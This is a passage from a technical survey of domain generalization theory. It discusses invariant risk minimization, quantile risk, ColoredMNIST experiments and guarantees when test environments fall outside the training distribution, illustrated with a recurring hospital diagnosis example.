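The causal predictor has three times the average risk of the best fixed one, and under this Q it doesn't have the lowest worst-case risk either. Among predictors that take only x, it has the lowest worst-case risk only if s has no upper limit, because then any weight on the marker can produce an unlimited error. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the invariant predictor minimizes the worst-case squared error under a similar condition, that in at least one possible environment the other inputs add no predictive information to the invariant ones. Our example doesn't meet this condition, because the marker always adds some information, however noisy the laboratory.

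### Three kinds of invariance

"Invariant" has several meanings in this literature. Let φ(X) be some set of features computed from the inputs.

- The conditional is invariant if the distribution of Y given φ(X) is the same in every environment.
- The optimal classifier is invariant if a single function w of φ(X) has the lowest possible risk in every environment at once. For squared error, this means that the average of Y given φ(X) is the same wherever the environments overlap.
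- The risk is invariant if a predictor f has the same R_e(f) in every environment.

An invariant conditional implies an invariant optimal classifier, provided that w can be any function. Other implications fail. To see this, let the variance of the noise in Y be v instead of 2, and allow it to differ between hospitals:

| What differs between hospitals | Predictor | Conditional | Optimal classifier | Risk |
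|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | X1 | Same | Same | Same (2) |
| v, with s = 1 everywhere | X1 | Differs | Same | Differs (v) |
| v, with s = 1 everywhere | X2 | Differs | Differs | Same (1) |
| How often a test result is uninformative | 0.3 × the result | Same | Same | Differs |

In the second row, exposure always predicts severity with a coefficient of 1, but patients scatter more widely around the prediction at some hospitals. In the third row, the prediction is the marker. The only error is laboratory noise, so the risk is constant even though the relation between marker and severity changes.

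The last row comes from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021). In its example, labels are +1 or −1, and each of two inputs can be −1, 0 or +1. The average label given either input is 0.3 times that input in every environment, so predicting 0.3 times either input is invariant. Loss is half the mean squared error. The first input is 0 a third of the time in every environment, so its predictor always has a loss of 0.47. The second is 0 in a share 1/3 + 2θ of cases, where θ depends on the environment, so its predictor has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the second predictor has the lower loss there. But in environments where the second input is nearly always 0, its loss approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting zero. A method can therefore identify the invariances correctly and still choose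 the wrong invariant predictor.

### What each approach assumes

The sampling bounds assume that environments are drawn at random from Q, but they don't require any feature to have a stable relation to the label. Invariance methods require a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across the training and test environments. They also require training environments that differ enough to expose the unstable relations. With these methods, the test environment needn't be drawn from any distribution, and everything else about it may change.

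An invariance method has nothing to find when no relation is stable across environments. For example, if two equal groups of hospitals have the same marginal distribution but follow opposite diagnostic rules, only a constant prediction is invariant. The sampling bounds still apply, but they guarantee only that the measured errors are close to the true ones.

Invariance methods need variety among the training hospitals, and random draws may not provide it. Ten hospitals drawn from the Q in our example all have s = 0.5 about 35% of the time. The data then contain no evidence that the marker's reliability can change, so an invariance method will choose the same weight as pooling, b = 0.8. That weight gives a risk of 3.6 at a hospital with s = 5.5.

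The two approaches also have different goals. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain that they want the lowest risk in the worst environment, however far it lies from the training ones. They aren't trying to minimize expected risk over environments, since pooling already does that.

### Invariant subsets and matched representations

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) search for causes by testing subsets of the input variables. For each subset, they check whether one regression fits every environment with the same residual distribution. The true set of direct causes passes with high probability. Any variable that appears in every accepted subset is therefore a cause at the chosen confidence level.

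In the linear example, the subset containing only X1 passes. The empty subset also passes, because severity has the same distribution at every hospital. Both subsets that contain X2 fail, because their regression coefficients depend on s. No variable appears in both accepted subsets, so the method doesn't identify a cause. This result is reasonable because differences in laboratory noise are not evidence about whether exposure causes the illness. If the variance of exposure also differed between hospitals, the empty subset would fail and the method would identify X1.

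An exhaustive search over 30 variables requires testing more than a billion subsets. The variables must also be meaningful quantities, such as exposure, rather than individual pixels in a scan. If v differs between hospitals, the residuals have different variances, so the method rejects even the correct subset.

Representation matching avoids the search over subsets. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf proposed an early version in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). They look for a transformation φ of the inputs X that makes the distribution of φ(X) differ as little as possible between environments, while keeping information that predicts the label. This is invariance of the marginal distribution of φ(X), which is different from all three kinds above.

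If only s varies, matching works well on the linear example, because exposure has the same distribution at every hospital and any combination that includes the marker does not. Now suppose that s = 1 everywhere and the variance t of exposure differs between hospitals. The only linear features with the same distribution at every hospital are then multiples of X2 − X1, so exact matching removes the effect of exposure, which causes the illness. The best prediction from this feature has a risk of t + 2/3. This change in t is ordinary covariate shift. The distribution of Y given both inputs stays the same, so pooling has a risk of 2/3 at every hospital.

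Some methods match the distribution of features given the label instead. That allows the features and label to be strongly related, but it can fail when the mix of labels or causes changes between environments.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require an invariant optimal classifier. Their method, IRM, chooses features φ and a function w to minimize

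Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), where w also minimizes R_e(w′ ∘ φ) over all w′ in every training environment e.

The constraint rules out features whose best use depends on the environment. The sum is necessary because a constant feature, though useless for prediction, satisfies the constraint whenever the average label is the same in every environment.

Checking the constraint exactly would require solving a separate optimization problem for every environment each time φ changes. Their practical version, IRMv1, absorbs w into φ and penalizes any environment where multiplying the predictions by a number other than 1 would reduce the risk:

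Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w × φ) at w = 1)² ].

With λ = 0 this is pooling. As λ grows, the solution approaches what we can call linear IRM, which enforces zero derivatives exactly.

Linear IRM works on our example with just two hospitals. For f = aX1 + bX2, the derivative is zero when

a² + 2ab + (3 + s)b² = a + 3b.

If the equation holds at two hospitals with different values of s, subtracting one hospital's equation from the other's gives b = 0. Then a² = a, so a is 0 or 1, and a = 1 has the lower risk. Linear IRM therefore returns the causal predictor exactly if the hospitals supply unlimited data.

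Minimizing the largest training risk does not have this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. With training hospitals at s = 0.5 and s = 5.5, all the weight goes on the second, which gives the predictor with b = 0.27 in our table. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as interpolation between training environments, whereas invariance makes extrapolation possible.

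### Quantile risk and the causal predictor

The quantile risk is the error level that a chosen fraction of environments stay within. Minimizing it can also lead to the causal predictor as that fraction goes to 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove this, assuming unlimited labels in each training environment.

The first step shows that the training risks become equal. Suppose the class contains a predictor f_0 with the same finite risk in every training environment, and risks can't be arbitrarily negative. With a normal distribution fitted to the training risks, the method minimizes

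μ̂(f) + z σ̂(f),

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the risks, and z is the standard normal quantile at the chosen level. The minimizer's objective can't exceed that of f_0, for which σ̂ = 0. So σ̂ is at most (μ̂(f_0) − μ_*)/z, where μ_* is a lower limit on the mean risk. As the level goes to 1, z goes to infinity and σ̂ to zero. The same holds for the smoothed estimate made of small bell curves, provided that the bandwidth can approach zero only when σ̂ does.

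**Theorem.** The only predictor with the lowest invariant risk is the causal one, under these conditions:

1. Y is a linear function of observed inputs plus noise.
2. The learner chooses among linear predictors.
3. The loss is squared error.
4. The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.
5. No other linear predictor has equal risks across the training environments at or below the causal predictor's risk.

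The theorem depends almost entirely on its fifth condition, and it is useful mainly because Eastwood and colleagues identify situations that satisfy that condition. In one such situation, every effect of Y undergoes its own shift in some training environment, and the remaining inputs vary enough to separate their influences. Earlier results required interventions on causes as well. In our example, two hospitals with different values of s are again enough, because equal risks force b = 0, and any a other than 1 would then raise the risk above 2.

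If v differs between hospitals instead, the fourth condition fails. With s = 1 everywhere, the linear predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across hospitals is X2 itself, which has a risk of 1. The method would then rely entirely on an effect of the illness, and its risk at a new hospital would equal that hospital's s. IRM can still find X1 here because the best coefficient on exposure hasn't changed.

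Even when all five conditions hold, convergence can be very slow. Under our Q, s has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so with many training hospitals the normal estimate gives

b = 2 / (3 + 1.5z).

Minimizing the smoothed estimate gives b = 0.41 at level 0.9 and b = 0.31 at level 0.99. Reducing b to 0.1 requires a level within 10^−29 of 1. Minimizing the true quantile risk never leads to the causal predictor under this Q. It gives b = 0.27 at any level above 0.9, since no hospital has s above 5.5. The smoothed estimate can give a smaller b because its assumed tail includes risks larger than any Q can produce.

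### How many environments invariance takes

Two environments are enough in the linear example because it has only one unstable input. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a more general problem. In their model, the label is +1 or −1 and shifts the means of two groups of normally distributed features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features but depends on the environment for the D environmental features. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features, with unlimited data from each of E environments.

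When E is greater than D, and under mild conditions that rule out coincidences, IRM returns the best predictor based on the invariant features. When E is at most D and the environmental shifts are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

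For example, suppose illness raises the averages of two unreliable markers, A and B, by 2 and 1 at one hospital and by 1 and 2 at another. A + B then rises by 3 at both. If the noise is also the same, the best predictor based on A + B is the same at both hospitals, so the sum appears invariant. At a new hospital where illness lowers both markers, that predictor would rate ill patients as healthier than well ones. The sum would rise by 4 at a third training hospital where illness raises both markers by 2, which would show that it is not invariant. No other combination of the two markers would appear invariant across all three.

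Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier shown that roughly d − r + d/r environments are sufficient, where d is the number of observed inputs and r is the number of independent features the predictor keeps. With 1,000 inputs generated by 10 invariant and 90 environmental features, their theorem gives about 1,090 environments if r = 10, whereas the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives 91. Both figures depend on the number of features, not on what share of failures is tolerated. In their experiments, though, Arjovsky and colleagues often found two or three environments sufficient.

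The problem is harder for nonlinear predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that does not use the environmental features for inputs near those of the training environments and behaves like the pooled predictor everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but four in a million training inputs, which makes its IRM penalty tiny. But in a sufficiently distant test environment, it behaves like the pooled predictor on almost all inputs. If the environmental features there are strongly related to the label in the opposite direction from training, its error can exceed 97%.

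This construction proves that a bad predictor can score nearly perfectly on the IRM objective, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. It also requires environments that barely overlap, as Kamath and colleagues point out. The construction would fail if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that pooling would then do about as well as IRM.

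Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which two training environments are enough, even for nonlinear features. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities are an analytic function of some underlying parameters, which means that the function's behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. Then, for almost any two training environments, any features that satisfy the full IRM constraint in both also satisfy it in the whole family. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the function can behave differently as soon as the parameters leave the training range.

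### When linear IRM accepts an unstable feature

The practical version of IRM can also fail for a reason that more environments don't fix. Kamath and colleagues show this with two inputs that are each +1 or −1. The first disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagrees with a probability β that varies. They train at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, with unlimited data, and test at β = 0.9. These are the losses, again half the squared error:

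| Environment | Pooling | Full IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.9 (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

To see why linear IRM does worst, let u be the prediction when both inputs are +1, and let r be the prediction when the first is +1 and the second is −1. By symmetry, reversing both inputs reverses the prediction. The derivative condition is then

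u²(0.9 − 0.8β) + r²(0.1 + 0.8β) = u(0.9 − β) + r(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal at two values of β, they are equal at all values. This happens when u = r = 0.8, the correct invariant predictor, and also when u is about 0.96 and r is about 0.29. The second solution depends on the unstable input, but it satisfies the condition because multiplying all its predictions by a single number would not improve them. A flexible w could adjust the two predictions separately, so full IRM rejects this solution.

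Linear IRM selects the second solution because it has a lower training loss, and adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 doesn't change this. All three methods' predictions have the same sign as the first input, so each method has a 0-1 error of 10% in every environment, and only the confidence of the predictions suffers. In experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 and pooling had about the same test loss in this setting, so the predicted disadvantage didn't appear in full.

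Limited data causes a further difficulty. Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. Linear IRM found an invariant predictor before the change, but afterwards it could find only the zero predictor. IRMv1 tolerates such errors if λ is moderate, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to set λ from the training environments.

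### How many labels invariance takes

Ahuja and colleagues compare how many labels pooling and a version of linear IRM need when the IRM constraint has some slack ε. They treat the training environments as fixed, and their guarantees cover the unseen environments that share the invariant relation.

Under covariate shift with a common conditional mean, pooling and IRM approach the same predictor, and neither has a clear advantage. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses at 95% confidence, with tolerances of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the bounds give about 8,500 labels in total for pooling and 9,000 for IRM.

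The invariant predictor and the predictor fitted to pooled data differ when an input is an effect of the label, or when a hidden factor influences both. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, pooling then converges to the wrong predictor, and more labels from the same environments don't correct it. With the same constants, IRM needs about 17,000 labels. Its distance from the invariant predictor is of order √ε and the number of labels grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many labels.

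The number of environments must also be of order m^k, where m is the number of inputs and k is the degree of the polynomial that generates them. With ten inputs, this is roughly 100 environments for k = 2 and 1,000 for k = 3.

### ColoredMNIST

Most of these methods have been tried on ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy in all three environments.

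In the original experiment, pooling was 17.1% accurate in the test environment and IRM 66.9%. Kamath and colleagues note that the comparison favoured IRM because its settings were chosen partly by test performance. Eastwood and colleagues reported a broader comparison in 2022. They started each method either from a random network or from one that had first trained on the pooled data:

| Method | Random start | Start from pooled training |
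|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| GroupDRO (lowest worst training risk) | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| Quantile risk minimization | 53.4% | 71.4% |
| V-REx (penalizes differences in risk) | 55.2% | 71.6% |

Pooling on images without colour reached 72.1%. With a random start, even the best method was 17 points lower, so the starting point matters a lot. The success of quantile minimization and V-REx is consistent with the theory, since a predictor based on shape has the same risk in all three environments. GroupDRO's failure is also consistent with it, because colour gives the lower error in both training environments.

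Later experiments on coloured digits changed the conditions. Wang, Wu and Zhang used many more training environments and a test in which colour was unrelated to the label, rather than one in which the correlation between them was reversed. Müller and colleagues used unlabelled test images to decide when to ignore colour.

The unlabelled test images do show that something has changed. Shape and colour point to the same label in 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments, but in only 30% of test images. If we know that shape is always 75% reliable, and that colour and shape err independently, we can work out the reliability of colour:

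reliability of colour = (agreement − 0.25) / 0.5.

At 30% agreement the formula gives 10%, so the best predictor chooses the opposite of the label the colour indicates and is 90% accurate, compared with 75% from shape alone. But a learner without the formula must infer what to do at 30% from training data at 65% and 70%. In both training environments the most accurate rule is to follow the colour, and nothing in the labels shows that this rule should ever reverse.

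A learner could fit a straight line through the two measured reliabilities of colour and extend it to 30% agreement between colour and shape. The formula is linear, so perfect measurements would give the right answer. But if each training reliability had a standard error of one percentage point, the extrapolated reliability would have a standard error of almost 11 points. The learner would also have to assume that shape stays reliable. If colour remained 90% reliable and shape fell to 25%, agreement would still be 30%, but the learner should keep following colour.

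## Test environments outside the distribution

The bounds on the average risk, the bad-environment rate and the quantile risk all assume that the new hospital is drawn from Q. Their proofs use this assumption in one step, which fails if the hospital comes from anywhere else.

### The step that fails

Each proof relies on being able to swap the new hospital with a training hospital without changing any probabilities. The training hospitals' errors are informative about the average risk because a new hospital's error is another draw from the same distribution. The proof for min-max ERM shuffles the training hospitals with a second sample from Q, and conformal prediction reorders the calibration hospitals and the new one. If the new hospital comes from somewhere else, the predictor still has a low average risk or bad-environment rate under Q, but this doesn't limit its error at the new hospital.

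The bounds also don't constrain performance on any set of environments that has probability zero under Q. Two predictors that differ only in their performance on such a set have the same average risk, bad-environment rate and quantile risk. Dwork and colleagues (2025) describe their goal as reasonable performance on every seen and unseen environment in a family, but their theorem bounds only the probability that the predictor fails in an environment drawn from Q.

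A low overall rate of bad environments guarantees little about rare ones. If the overall rate is γ, the rate within a hospital type with probability p under Q can be as high as γ/p. With γ = 5%, a quarter of the hospitals can be bad in a type that makes up 20% of Q, and all of them can be bad in a type that makes up 4%, as rural hospitals might. The pass-all test certifies a rate of 5% with 59 hospitals, but a sample of that size would contain only two or three rural hospitals on average, and none 9% of the time.

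### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose all N training hospitals treat only adults and the new one treats only children. In one possible world, children with high readings are ill and those with low readings are healthy. In another, it is the other way round. The two worlds are identical in every other respect, so the training data have the same distribution in both and the learner arrives at the same predictor f. Each child gets a wrong diagnosis from f in exactly one of the worlds. The error rates at the new hospital therefore satisfy

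R_1(f) + R_2(f) = 1,

and the larger of the two is at least 50%. If children are only a share u of the new hospital's patients, the sum is at least u and the larger error is at least u/2. More training data can't help. The children's unlabelled readings can't help either, because they have the same distribution in both worlds.

The argument also holds if the new hospital treats adults, as the training hospitals do. The new hospital could follow the usual diagnostic rule in one world and the opposite rule in the other, and the two errors would again add up to 1.

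Any guarantee outside Q therefore needs an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. A restricted hypothesis class can do this if the labels for adults determine the labels for children, but a small class is not enough by itself. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees every label, without noise, in a growing finite region of an infinite input set and has to work out the correct labels everywhere else. If the order in which inputs appear is fixed, any finite class is learnable, because some finite region separates every pair of hypotheses. But for a class of more than two hypotheses, no fixed amount of data is enough for every order.

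With three hypotheses and two possible labels, at least two of the hypotheses give the same label at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can show a learner any number of those inputs before one where the pair differs. A proof that a model can learn to add long numbers from short ones therefore applies only to examples ordered from short to long, and the same model could fail with another order.

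*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training environments together cover every possible value of the causal factors, though not necessarily in the same proportions as the test environment. It cites a 2021 result by Ahuja and colleagues that, without such overlap, generalization is impossible even in a simple linear setting. For example, if every training patient has a reading below 5 and is healthy, the cutoff for illness could be anywhere from 5 upwards.

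### When the mix of hospitals changes

The assumption about Q can fail in three ways:

- The new hospital comes from a distribution Q′ that contains the same kinds of hospital as Q in different proportions.
- Q′ produces kinds of hospital that Q never does.
- The training hospitals were never independent draws from the population of interest, perhaps because they volunteered or belong to the same chain.

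A change in proportions is the easiest to repair. Suppose no set of environments is more than B times as likely under Q′ as under Q. Let A be the set of environments where f has an error above τ. Then

Q′(A) ≤ B × Q(A),

so the bad-environment rate grows at most B-fold. For B = 3, a rate of 5% becomes at most 15%. The average risk also grows at most B-fold, and so does the share of patients whose true label falls outside a conformal prediction set. A team that wants a rate of 10% under Q′ can certify 3.3% under Q, which takes 89 hospitals in the pass-all test instead of 29.

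No finite B exists if Q′ includes new kinds of hospital. The total variation distance v, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and Q′ give to any one set of environments, still applies. By definition,

Q′(A) ≤ Q(A) + v.

With v = 0.1, a rate of 5% again becomes at most 15%. But more training hospitals can't reduce the added v, so this inequality can't guarantee a rate below 10% at that distance.

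Both limits assume that the shift falls entirely on bad hospitals. A team that knows the new proportions can estimate the new rate more closely. Suppose a tool fails at 30% of rural hospitals and 2% of others, and the rural share rises from 10% to 40%. Its bad-environment rate rises from 4.8% to 13.2%, while the bound for B = 4 is 19.2%. The team can estimate the new rate by giving each rural hospital a weight of 4 and each other hospital a weight of 2/3. The uneven weights reduce precision, so 100 hospitals give about as much precision as 50 equally weighted ones. The calculation also assumes that the new rural hospitals resemble those in the sample.

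If the new proportions are unknown, the team can still assume a limit on how far they have moved. Najafi, Sani and Farnia (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, give the example of a developer who can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but hopes to release it in New York. Each user is an environment. The developer collects one loss per user, then finds the reweighting of users that makes the result as bad as possible within a chosen divergence ε from equal weights. For the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, the highest possible bad-environment rate is

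γ + √(εγ(1 − γ)),

as long as this is at most 1. A rate of 5% becomes 11.9% for ε = 0.1 and 26.8% for ε = 1. Najafi and colleagues prove that the extra slack from sampling vanishes as the numbers of users and of records per user grow. In their experiments with populations of users whose images differed in resolution or colour, the bounds held for the new population. Everything depends on ε, though, and data from Hong Kong don't reveal how different New York is.

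This kind of assumption can improve the guarantee without improving the predictor. The formula above increases with γ, so the predictor with the lowest bad-environment rate under Q also has the lowest worst-case rate. The same holds for 0-1 losses when the shift affects patients within a single environment. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the general result that, for classification, assuming a small f-divergence (the family that includes chi-squared) between training and test distributions gives no advantage over ERM.

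We can sometimes treat a biased choice of training hospitals as a change in proportions. Suppose hospital e joins the study with probability w(e), and w̄ is the average of w over Q. The training hospitals are then drawn from a distribution in which e has w(e)/w̄ times its probability under Q. To get back to Q, we can use B = w̄/w_min, where w_min is the smallest joining probability. If hospitals join with probability 30% on average and never less than 10%, B is 3. If some kinds of hospital would never join, no finite B works.

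Dependence between hospitals needs a different correction. Suppose 29 hospitals pass the test but belong to five chains, and hospitals in a chain share so much equipment and training that they all pass or all fail. If the chains are independent draws, the team has only five observations, and its 95% confidence upper bound on the bad-environment rate rises from 10% to 45%.

### Mixtures of the training environments

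Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, drop Q and assume that the new environment is some mixture of the N training environments, with unknown weights λ_1 to λ_N. This assumption would hold for a new clinic that takes patients from the areas around existing hospitals, if it measures and diagnoses them exactly as those hospitals would. The risk in the mixture is Σ λ_i R_i(f), which can't exceed the largest training risk, so the natural method is to minimize that largest risk.

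As with the bad-environment rate, pooling can do worse even with unlimited data. Suppose that every patient looks the same, and that all patients are ill at one hospital but only half are ill at another. Pooling gives each patient a 75% probability of illness. Its cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label) is 0.84 at the second hospital, while a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 at both hospitals.

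For finite samples, the bound contains the Rademacher complexity of the class and a confidence term of order

√(s(λ)/(Nn)), where s(λ) = N Σ λ_i²

when all hospitals supply n records. The factor s(λ) is 1 for equal weights and N if all the weight is on one hospital. Ten hospitals with 1,000 records each therefore count as 10,000 records for an even mixture, but only 1,000 for the least favourable one. Unlike in the two-stage model, nothing in the bound shrinks only with N, because the N hospitals already contain every kind of patient the learner will face.

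Few new hospitals will be exact mixtures of old ones. For other targets, Mohri and colleagues add the largest possible loss multiplied by the ℓ1 distance to the nearest mixture. This distance is the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The added term can be large even for an unremarkable hospital. In the blood marker example, a new hospital whose readings centre on 0 is halfway between the kinds centred on +1 and −1, but its distance from the nearest mixture is about 1.1. For the 0-1 loss, the bound is then above 100%. (Half the ℓ1 distance would be a valid correction for this loss, but that still adds 55 percentage points.)

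*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) also proves a bound for environments near the set of mixtures, using a divergence that depends on the hypothesis class. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* points out that this bound grows in proportion to both the largest discrepancy between any two training environments and the new environment's distance from the mixtures. More varied training hospitals can therefore loosen the bound, although they also put more possible hospitals near a mixture.

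### Distance from the training environments

Many other bounds add a multiple of some distance to the training risk, much as the classic bound for domain adaptation does.

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) reviews several distances between distributions and proposes using them to certify how well a method will do on unseen environments. A popular choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every reading at a hospital shifts by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1, but the ℓ1 distance can be as high as 2 if readings take only certain values.

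A recent example is Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*. If changing an input's features by a distance t changes the loss by at most L × t, their bound for a new environment T is

R_T(f) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(f) + L × W(T, mixture with weights π),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the weights π can be any mixture of the training environments. A related result separates two causes of a higher risk: changes in how common each label is, and changes in the features of the patients who have that label.

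Calculating W requires labelled data from T, because a distance that ignored labels would be zero for a hospital whose patients match those in training but whose diagnoses are reversed. A team with enough labelled data from T could measure the tool's error directly.

Yeom and colleagues derive a version of the bound that a learner can minimize during training. It replaces the distance between features with the sum of an alignment loss, a measure of scatter within the training environments, and R, the diameter of the feature space. No Wasserstein distance in that space can exceed R, and the other two terms are never negative, so their sum with R is never a tighter limit than R alone, however well training aligns the features. The training method may still work well, but this inequality can't explain why.

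Najafi and colleagues also allow Q′ to differ from Q by a limited Wasserstein distance, which lets new kinds of user appear. Each existing user calculates the highest average loss within some distance ρ_i of their own data, and the developer finds the worst way to divide a total budget among the ρ_i. A model that tolerates small changes to its inputs gets a better bound. The theorem covers only the average loss, though their experiments suggest that a similar method might work for the whole distribution of losses. As before, someone has to supply the budget.

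Deng and colleagues (2020) proved guarantees for training environments that form a cover, meaning every possible environment is close to one of them in H-divergence. If the environments are hospitals, a model's error at any hospital within distance r of a training hospital is at most its error at that training hospital plus r. But the training data can't be used to confirm that every unseen hospital is that close.

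### Known transformations

Sometimes a team knows how new environments will differ. Images may be rotated or brighter, or a laboratory may use a reagent that adds a constant to every reading. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) assume a known collection 𝒯 of transformations that change the inputs but not the labels. The possible environments are one training environment and its transformed versions.

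The learner applies every transformation to its own data and runs min-max ERM on the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis's worst error over 𝒯 is within ε of the best achievable in the class H if the number of labelled examples is of order

(vc(H ∘ 𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where vc(H ∘ 𝒯) is the VC dimension of the rules that first transform an input and then apply a hypothesis.

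Data from one hospital is enough here, because the learner can generate data for the others by applying the transformations. With k transformations and a class of VC dimension v, the combined rules, which apply a transformation and then a rule from the class, have VC dimension at most of order v + log k, so doubling k adds only a constant to the bound. For linear transformations and neural networks whose first layer can be any linear map, the combined dimension is at most v, because a linear transformation followed by a linear layer is another linear layer. For other transformations, Montasser and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension 1 whose combined dimension is arbitrarily large. Any learner that must return a rule from the class then needs a number of examples at least proportional to the combined dimension.

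The guarantee is relative to the best worst-case error in the class, which may be high. In the blood marker example, a team might have data from a hospital with mean +1 and know that the other reagent lowers every reading by 2. The team can then reproduce data from the other kind of hospital perfectly, but no fixed threshold has an error below 34.1% at both kinds.

The min-max rule can also choose badly when every hypothesis has high error under the same transformation in 𝒯. If that error is 49%, the rule may return a hypothesis with 49% error under every transformation. Montasser and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which picks the hypothesis with low error under as many transformations as possible.

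The team still has to list the right transformations and know that they preserve labels. For example, rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn changes its label to 9. A hospital where the disease presents differently does not differ from the first hospital by a label-preserving transformation.

### Interpolation and extrapolation as a repeated game

People often say that pooling can interpolate between training environments but can't extrapolate beyond them. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* makes this precise using weighted combinations. Interpolation allows any non-negative weights that add up to 1, which gives the mixtures described above. Extrapolation also allows negative weights down to −α, provided the total is still 1.

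For a single new environment, the worst interpolation puts all the weight on the environment with the highest risk. The worst extrapolation also gives each of the others a weight of −α, which raises the weight on the highest-risk environment above 1. If a tool has errors of 10, 20 and 30% at three hospitals and α = 0.1, the error is 30% under the worst interpolation and 1.2 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 33% under the worst extrapolation. Extrapolation therefore penalizes differences in error between hospitals.

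The paper's main results concern a game with many rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a combination of a fixed set of environments, and the learner then sees every predictor's risk in that combination. Regret is the learner's total risk minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. The risks are strongly convex in the predictor's parameters, meaning they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere.

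With interpolation, the best achievable regret after T rounds is of order log T, even if the learner knows all the environments in advance. A learner can achieve this by pooling, which means fitting one predictor to everything seen so far. The regret per round then falls roughly as (log T)/T.

Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex function from another can leave a function that is not convex. Against an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, the lower bound on regret is of order √T. Pooling with random noise added to the objective attains this rate but requires minimizing a non-convex function. Any algorithm with regret that grows more slowly than T could approximate the largest set of unconnected points in a network, which is NP-hard, so an efficient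 algorithm with such regret exists only if P = NP.

These results support pooling only for a limited kind of new environment. No weighting of adult hospitals, positive or negative, produces data on children, so the game doesn't cover the new hospital from the two-world argument. The learner also gets full information about each environment after making its predictions, and its error can be high even when its regret is low if no single predictor does well.

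### Competing with the worst hypothesis that fits

Dwork and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the N training environments and place no condition on the test environment. No useful bound on the error itself can then hold in every case, by the two-world argument. They instead compare the learner with the hypotheses that the training environments do not rule out.

Suppose some hypothesis h* in the class has an error of at most α in every training environment. It doesn't need to do well in the new one. Let H_β be the strict benchmark set for a threshold β ≥ α, that is, all hypotheses with an error of at most β in every training environment. The learner must return a predictor f̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible environment e′ satisfies

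R_{e′}(f̂) ≤ max_{h∈H_β} R_{e′}(h) + ε.

Any member of H_β meets this requirement, so finding one is enough. The comparison is with the worst member because the training environments give no reason to prefer one member to another. When β = α, even complete knowledge of those environments would show only that h* is in the set.

For example, e′ could consist of a single patient with a known diagnosis. If all members of H_β give that patient the same label, the requirement means that f̂ must give it too, for any ε below 1. If the members disagree, f̂ can give either label.

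For example, suppose patients are ill when a marker exceeds 5, the hypotheses are all possible cutoffs, and β is 10%. The table gives the highest error of any surviving cutoff at each of two new hospitals. Readings are spread evenly over the stated ranges.

| Training hospitals | Surviving cutoffs | New hospital with readings 3–7 | New hospital with readings 0–10, where illness starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
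| Any number with readings 0–10 | 4 to 6 | 25% | 40% |
| The same, plus one with readings 4–6 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 5% | 32% |

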